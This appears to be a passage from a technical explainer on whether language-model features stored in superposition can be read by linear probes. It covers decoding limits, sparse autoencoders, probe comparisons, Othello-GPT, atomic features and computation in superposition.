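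The evidence from realistic networks is weaker. Stevinson and colleagues trained image classifiers with a narrow layer before the final scores and checked whether the inner products between class vectors predicted which other classes' scores an attack would raise or lower. For ten classes, the correlation between prediction and result was 0.89 when the narrow layer had two dimensions and 0.16 when it had ten. However, the classifier with two dimensions classified 59% of ordinary images correctly, compared with 89% for the one with ten. The researchers conclude that superposition is sufficient but not necessary for vulnerability to these attacks, since an attack exploits whichever weakness requires the smallest change.

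They also trained classifiers without a narrow layer and varied the weight decay. Stronger weight decay reduced the activations' effective number of dimensions from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. In Prieto's autoencoders, the same penalty made features that occur together more likely to share directions. Weight decay may therefore make familiar combinations easier to store while giving an attacker more interference to exploit.

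## Could language models keep their features readable by linear probes?

Linear probes can read a million features from 4,096 neurons as long as few enough of them are active at once. For these sizes and a tolerance of 0.5, the table shows how many active features k each decoder can handle.

| Decoder | Every input | Typical inputs |
|---|---|---|
| One matrix multiply | 4 guaranteed with random signs, 10 with a Reed–Solomon code; impossible above 64 | 26 |
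| Basis pursuit | about 107 | about 373 |

The limit of 64 is for binary features and falls to 33 if features can also be negative. The figure of 26 is for getting all million readings right at once, while a single probe can handle 96 active features with the same 1% chance of failure. The figures for basis pursuit assume random representation vectors and activations without noise.

Whether a language model stays within these limits depends mostly on k and hardly at all on the number of features. The upper limit for linear decoding is 68 with 100,000 features, 64 with a million, and still 64 with a billion.

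*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) compares the decoders for a million features with 100 active. It gives about 920 dimensions for nonlinear decoding and about 20,000 for linear decoding, and notes that a typical width of 4,096 lies in between. These figures set the constants in the formulas to 1. By the sharper formulas, basis pursuit needs about 1,325 dimensions on typical inputs, and a linear decoder needs at least 9,700 to read binary features on every input. So 4,096 neurons are too few for linear decoding if k is 100. They are enough for basis pursuit, but barely enough if it has to work on every input.

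### How many features are active at once?

Researchers can estimate k by counting how many of an SAE's learned features, or *latents*, are active on an average input, but this number depends partly on the SAE's settings. In a TopK SAE, researchers choose it before training. For example, *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) used 32 active latents for its smallest SAEs and 128 for its largest. Other SAEs penalize active latents, and the strength of the penalty largely determines how many remain active.

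The activations limit how few latents can be active, because too few reconstruct them badly. But the error usually falls gradually as more latents become active, so researchers have to decide where to stop. On GPT-2, for example, O'Neill and colleagues' sparse coding method used about half as many active features as their SAE, but its error was somewhat larger.

Latents also may not match features one to one. A latent that represents several features that usually occur together makes the count too low, and a feature split among several latents makes it too high. Peng and colleagues found that medium-sized SAEs were worse than small ones at detecting the prefix "a" with a single latent, apparently because narrower latents for longer prefixes activated in its place on some inputs. The largest SAEs detected the prefix well again. This dip in performance disappeared when the smaller SAEs were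 given as many active latents as the largest ones, so the choice of k can also affect which features an SAE seems to find.

Deng, Tao and Benton (2023), in *Measuring Feature Sparsity in Language Models*, tried to measure k more directly. They generated artificial activations with a known number of active features, decomposed them by sparse coding and checked which statistic gave the right number. Counting the nonzero coefficients overestimated it. Dividing the sum of the coefficients by the largest one worked much better, as did a variant that also penalizes reconstruction error. Both estimates were accurate up to about 20 active features and then leveled off.

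Deng and colleagues applied the second statistic to the token embeddings of models from the BERT, TinyStories and GPT families. The values fell within the range where the method had worked on artificial data, and they grew with embedding width, but more slowly than the width. In four BERT models, the first and last layers were the sparsest. These models are small and old, and Deng and colleagues warn that the method may get worse when features greatly outnumber dimensions, because the activations then look almost like Gaussian noise. This warning is relevant to the running case, which has 244 features per dimension.

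Their statistic is also more relevant to linear decoding than a plain count of active features. Suppose one feature is active with strength 1 and another hundred with strength 0.1. The plain count is 101, but the sum of the strengths, which matters for linear decoding on every input, is only 11, and the sum of their squares, which matters on typical inputs, is 2. Exact recovery by basis pursuit depends on the plain count, so this input is close to the basis pursuit limit of 107 but far below both upper limits for linear decoding. If texts activate a few features strongly and many weakly, a language model is further below the limits for linear decoding than the number of active latents suggests.

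### Some features or all of them

People can mean three different things when they say that a model's features are linearly readable:

- linear probes can read some features that researchers have chosen;
- linear probes can read every feature the layer stores;
- the model itself reads its features this way.

A layer can satisfy the claim about chosen features without satisfying the claim about every feature. Suppose a layer with 4,096 neurons represents a million features and has a separate dimension for each of 1,000 of them. A linear probe can read any of these 1,000 features without interference, even if hundreds of others are active. The other 999,000 features have to share the remaining 3,096 dimensions, and no linear decoder can read all of them on every input if more than 55 can be active at once. A researcher who tested only the 1,000 features with their own dimensions would find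 that every probe works perfectly.

There are reasons to expect something like this in trained networks. The toy models of Elhage and colleagues gave the most important features their own dimensions, and in the autoencoders of Prieto and colleagues, a linear decoder did well only on the most frequent words. Researchers tend to probe for properties such as sentiment or grammatical number, which are probably among the easiest features to read because they are common and useful for predicting text.

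Even for one feature, a probe's test score is an average over texts, usually ones similar to the training texts. It doesn't show that the error stays below a fixed tolerance for every combination of features.

Whether linear probes can read every feature also depends on what counts as a feature. Garg and colleagues count any function from texts to numbers as a feature, and no layer can make all of these functions readable by linear probes. For example, if a layer stores only two binary features, along perpendicular directions, a linear probe with a cutoff can detect either one but not whether exactly one is present. We therefore need a list of features before we can ask whether linear probes can read them all.

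### Do nonlinear probes find more?

If a layer stored many features in a form that linear probes can't read, nonlinear probes should often do much better. Recent comparisons on language models mostly find small differences between the two kinds of probe.

Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, probed 25 models in six languages for a word's inflection, such as plural or past tense, and its *lexeme*, the dictionary word behind a form ("walk" for "walked"). At each layer, they trained a linear probe and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) with 64 hidden units. In English, the linear probe was about 90–100% accurate on inflection at every depth. Its accuracy on lexemes started at 80–100% and declined in deeper layers. The decline was steepest in Turkish, from 95% to 25%.

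The MLP did only slightly better than the linear probe on lexemes at most depths. If lexical identity becomes increasingly nonlinear in deeper layers, as Li and Subramani describe, the MLP should have recovered much of what the linear probe lost. It may have been too small to do so, since it had to tell all the lexemes apart using only 64 intermediate values.

They also checked whether the probes were just memorizing. They assigned a random label to each word form, trained the same kinds of probe on these labels, and subtracted that accuracy from the accuracy on the real labels. The difference was 0.4–0.6 for inflection but close to zero for lexemes, and on average it was smaller for MLPs than for linear probes. The result for lexemes is hard to interpret, because a probe can only learn random labels for word forms if it can recognize the forms, which is almost the same task as recognizing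 lexemes.

Probes for truthfulness show a similar pattern. *Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?* (2026) compares linear and MLP probes on Llama-3.1, Mistral and Qwen2.5, using English, Hindi and Hinglish, a mixture of the two. The score is AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. The MLP scored higher in 10 of 18 comparisons, by at most 0.030. It scored lower in the other eight, at worst 0.699 against the linear probe's 0.893. An MLP can represent any linear function, so such a large drop must come from how the MLP was trained, not from information missing in the activations.

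Nonlinear probes sometimes score higher than linear ones without changing the conclusion. *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?* (2026) compared the two for testing whether models keep track of direction and orientation. The nonlinear probes were more accurate overall, but the differences between models and layers remained the same.

A higher score can also come from the probe itself, because a nonlinear probe may compute a property that the layer never represented. *When VLMs Destroy What They Know* (2026) tests for this in CLIP with probes for spatial relations. In an early layer, an MLP probe scored 0.214 on the paper's scale, far above the linear probe. But the same kind of MLP scored 0.218 when given only the caption's words, without their order. In the last layer, the linear probe scored 0.066 and the MLP 0.086, both well below the 0.359 that a linear probe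 reached on the word list. The paper concludes that CLIP loses the spatial relation rather than encoding it nonlinearly.

These comparisons support the claim that linear probes can read many chosen features about as well as small MLPs can. They are weaker evidence about nonlinear decoding in general. Basis pursuit removes interference because it is given the representation vectors of all the features. An MLP trained on labels for one property has to learn from those labels alone which other features interfere and how to correct for them. If the interference is small on most test texts, correcting for it would also improve the MLP's score very little. We would therefore expect near-equal scores if the features are linearly readable, but also if a better decoder exists and training did not find it.

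### When a linear probe fails

A linear probe can fail on a feature that the layer represents, as in the earlier example of two features stored on one line. Shi and colleagues therefore distinguish the claim that some decoder can extract information about a feature from the stronger claim that a particular class of decoders can read it accurately.

Sometimes a linear probe fails because the researchers chose the wrong target. This happened with Othello-GPT, a small language model that learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from lists of earlier moves. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained probes to read whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes did poorly and nonlinear probes did well, which suggested that the model represented the board nonlinearly. A year later, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg found that linear probes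 worked well when trained to read whether a disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent.

This can happen when a feature is the product of two others. For one square, let u be 1 if the disc belongs to the player about to move, −1 if it belongs to the opponent and 0 if the square is empty. Let s be 1 if black moves next and −1 if white does. The color of the disc, with 1 for black and −1 for white, is su. Suppose the layer stores u and s linearly, and that they are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative. The color then has zero correlation with both u and s, so the best linear estimate from these two features is the same for every position. A nonlinear probe can still recover the color by multiplying u and s.

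In Othello-GPT, a failed linear probe led researchers to a better description of the board, and the apparent evidence for a nonlinear code disappeared. This won't always happen. Csordás, Potts and colleagues (2024) found a code that stayed nonlinear in recurrent networks, an older type of network that reads a sequence one symbol at a time. When trained to repeat sequences of symbols, some small networks stored a given symbol in the same direction at every position and distinguished the positions by magnitude.

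An idealized version fits in one dimension. Let three symbols t₁, t₂ and t₃ each be 1 or −1, and store them as

x = t₁ + 0.4t₂ + 0.16t₃.

The second and third terms together never exceed 0.56 in magnitude, so the sign of x gives t₁. After we subtract t₁, the sign of the remainder gives t₂, and subtracting 0.4t₂ leaves the third term. Matching pursuit works the same way. A linear probe can also read t₁ from the sign of x, but the best cutoff for t₂ is right for only six of the eight sequences.

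*Llama Scope* (2024), a paper on SAEs for Llama-3.1-8B, lists the work by Csordás and colleagues as a counterexample to the superposition hypothesis, although it still describes the hypothesis as valuable. But in the idealized version, x is a weighted sum of the feature values, so the layer stores the features linearly even though linear probes can't read them all. The code also needs precision, because each symbol is 2.5 times smaller than the one before and later symbols eventually become too small to distinguish from noise. It is not known how common such codes are in large language models.

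### New combinations of features

A probe that works well on familiar texts can still fail on unfamiliar combinations of features. Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested this on artificial data, where they knew the true features and could control which ones occurred together.

Each input had k active features with values between 0 and 1, and a random matrix mapped them to fewer dimensions. The task was to tell whether feature 1 was above 0.5. Feature 1 occurred only with features from the first half of the list in the training data, and only with features from the second half in the test data.

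The researchers compared a linear probe on the activations with several methods that first estimate the feature values and then apply a linear classifier to the estimates. One was FISTA, a faster version of the iterative method ISTA. With the true representation vectors, FISTA was about 97% accurate on new combinations at every size tested, from 50 to 10,000 features. With up to 500 features, FISTA with learned vectors reached 92% and the linear probe 83%. With many more features, learning the vectors became too hard and the linear probe overtook FISTA. SAEs had no consistent advantage over the linear probe at any size.

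The linear probe may have reached only 83% accuracy because it learned to rely on features that accompany feature 1 in training, or simply because of interference from other active features. A rough calculation suggests that interference alone can cause this many errors. One setting had 100 features in 47 dimensions, with ten active at a time. If the representation vectors are random and the probe points along feature 1's own vector, the nine other active features typically shift its reading by √(9/(3 · 47)), or about 0.25. Shifts of that size put the reading on the wrong side of 0.5 about 20% of the time, even when the combinations of features are familiar. A fitted probe can do better, but 83% accuracy alone is not evidence that the probe learned a shortcut.

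The experiments suggest that the SAEs did poorly mainly because their learned representation vectors pointed in the wrong directions. Vompa suggests that SAEs fail on new combinations because their encoders are limited to roughly linear decoding, but the results hardly improved when Barin-Pacela and colleagues replaced an SAE's encoder with FISTA and kept its learned vectors. A better decoder can't make up for wrong vectors. More data didn't help the SAEs much either. In the setting with 100 features, about 1,000 training examples were enough for FISTA with learned vectors to recover the feature values almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.98, while the SAEs still did worse.

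On real language models, the differences were much smaller. The researchers used eight text classification tasks, such as identifying a topic or the sentiment of a review:

| Method | Gemma-2-2B, accuracy | Pythia-70M, accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| FISTA with learned vectors | 95.79% | 92.38% |
| Linear probe on activations | 95.62% | 92.21% |
| SAE | 94.63% | 92.21% |

FISTA, a nonlinear method, was best on average, but it beat the linear probe by less than 0.2 percentage points on both models. These tests used natural text and did not include new combinations of concepts, because no public natural-text benchmark withholds known combinations. The large failures so far have all been on artificial data.

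### Atomic features

To test whether linear probes can read every feature, researchers need a way to find features without choosing them in advance. Work by Peng and colleagues gives some evidence that a definite list of features exists. Three of these researchers earlier proved the squared rule for linear decoding, but the newer theory does not assume that features are linearly readable.

It assumes that x = Az with at most k active features, none of them negative, and that the representation vectors have length 1 and satisfy

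‖Av‖ ≥ γ‖v‖ for every 2k-sparse v,

where γ is a fixed positive number. This is the lower half of restricted isometry, so some decoder can recover z, but the layer may have too few dimensions for one matrix multiply to read all the features.

Peng and colleagues' first theorem shows that the list is essentially unique if the features also occur in sufficiently varied combinations. No other list describes the activations exactly with fewer active features per text, and any shorter list needs at least twice as many active features on some texts. They call the features on this list *atomic*. If the theory is right, k is a definite property of the model, unlike the k of an SAE, which researchers choose.

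The theory predicts that larger SAEs should keep the most common features that smaller ones find, and that SAEs trained on different data should agree on features that are common in both. To test this, the researchers trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on two models that turn whole texts into vectors of 3,072 and 4,096 dimensions. They counted two latents as matching if the cosine between their representation vectors was at least 0.7. About 70% of the latents in SAEs with 4,096 latents had a match in every larger SAE. Between SAEs trained on different data, 26–59% of latents matched, compared with at most 15% for principal component analysis, a standard method for finding the main directions in data.

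This is good evidence that many SAE latents are not accidents of a particular training run. But we can't conclude much from it about whether linear probes can read every feature, because the method is more likely to find features that are easy to read. The SAEs have TopK encoders, which are close to linear decoders, so a feature that only a more powerful decoder can read would probably not get its own latent, and these tests would miss it.

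There are also few enough stable latents for linear decoding to be easy. In the model with 3,072 dimensions, 72.6% of 4,096 latents is about 2,970, slightly fewer than the number of dimensions. That many vectors can be linearly independent, in which case a linear decoder could read each one without interference from the others, however many are active. The larger SAEs contain far more latents, but a match between two SAEs doesn't measure how accurately either reads a feature.

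The same experiments do support the claim about chosen features. The researchers picked known properties, including word prefixes, cities and biological species, and looked for the single latent that best detected each one with a cutoff. Detection on new texts generally improved with SAE size and was best in the two largest sizes. So for these properties, a nearly linear decoder works better when it has more latents to choose from.

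### What does the next layer need?

A neuron in the next layer can respond to a linearly accessible feature in one step. This creates pressure during training to keep useful features in that form, even though nothing requires language models to be readable by researchers.

This reason applies only to features that the next layer uses, and it can't use all of them separately. An MLP layer in a language model often has four times as many neurons as the model is wide, which is 16,384 for a width of 4,096. With 32 such layers, there are about 524,000 neurons in total. Even if every one of them read a different feature, they would cover only about half of a million features. (Attention layers read the activations too, but they also have a limited number of weights.)

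A neuron can also respond to many features at once, and a network can compute with features without first producing a separate estimate of each. Hänni and colleagues showed how a network can do this when the task is to check, for every pair of binary features, whether both are present. A neuron that adds the two features, subtracts 1 and applies a ReLU outputs 1 if both are present and 0 otherwise. But a million features form 500 billion pairs, too many for each to have its own neuron.

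In their construction, each neuron instead adds up a random group of features, subtracts 1 and applies a ReLU. A later layer tests whether features i and j are both active by averaging the outputs of all neurons whose groups contain both. If both are active, each of these neurons outputs at least 1. If i is active but j is not, a neuron outputs 0 unless its group contains another active feature. This is rare when few features are active, so the average stays close to 0.

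The number of neurons needed for all pairs of m features grows like m^(2/3), apart from logarithmic factors, even if the input features are in superposition. Ignoring those factors and taking a constant of 1, a million features would need 10,000 neurons for their 500 billion pairs. The construction still depends on linear accessibility, because each neuron adds up a group of stored features, and it can only do so if a weighted sum of activations gives a good estimate of their total. The results for the pairs are also linearly readable. Errors would build up over many layers, so Hänni and colleagues add layers that correct them.

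Computing new features takes more dimensions than storing them. As Shi and colleagues summarize the result, Adler and Shavit (2024) proved in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* that a network of fixed depth and width d can compute at most on the order of d²/log d new features if it must be able to handle every task in certain families. Storing that many binary features takes only about log d dimensions.

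The number of weights limits how many features a layer can compute. Suppose a layer has to compute a million new features, each indicating whether a particular pair of old features is present. Specifying one pair out of 500 billion takes about 39 bits, so specifying a million pairs takes 39 million bits. If the way the layers store their features is fixed, the weights have to contain this information. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has only 16.8 million weights, so each would have to carry at least 2.3 bits. If only two features are active at once, a layer of this width could store far more features than a matrix of this size could compute. In practice, then, computing features may limit their number before linear readability does.

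None of this shows what trained models do. To find that out, researchers have to change a feature inside a model and check whether the model's behavior changes as expected. Shi and colleagues rank claims about features on six levels. The claim that a probe can read a feature is near the bottom, and the claim that the model itself uses the feature is near the top. They also note that a later layer may use a feature without reconstructing its value to any particular accuracy.

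How researchers measure the effect of a change also matters. Li and Subramani added vectors to the activations to turn, for example, a past tense into an "-ing" form, and this worked well in most models. But they judged success by the output of their linear probe, which doesn't show that the model reads the feature the same way. In the Othello-GPT experiments, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg also checked the model's predictions. They changed the owner of a disc by moving the activations along the direction their linear probe had found, and the model's predicted moves changed to fit the new board.

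Vompa suggests that a model might also decode some features nonlinearly over several layers, which would let it store them more densely than standard SAEs can read. A linear probe on one layer could then fail on a feature that a probe a few layers later reads easily, because the model has removed the interference by that point. To test this, researchers would need to follow the same feature through successive layers, on texts with unusual combinations of features.
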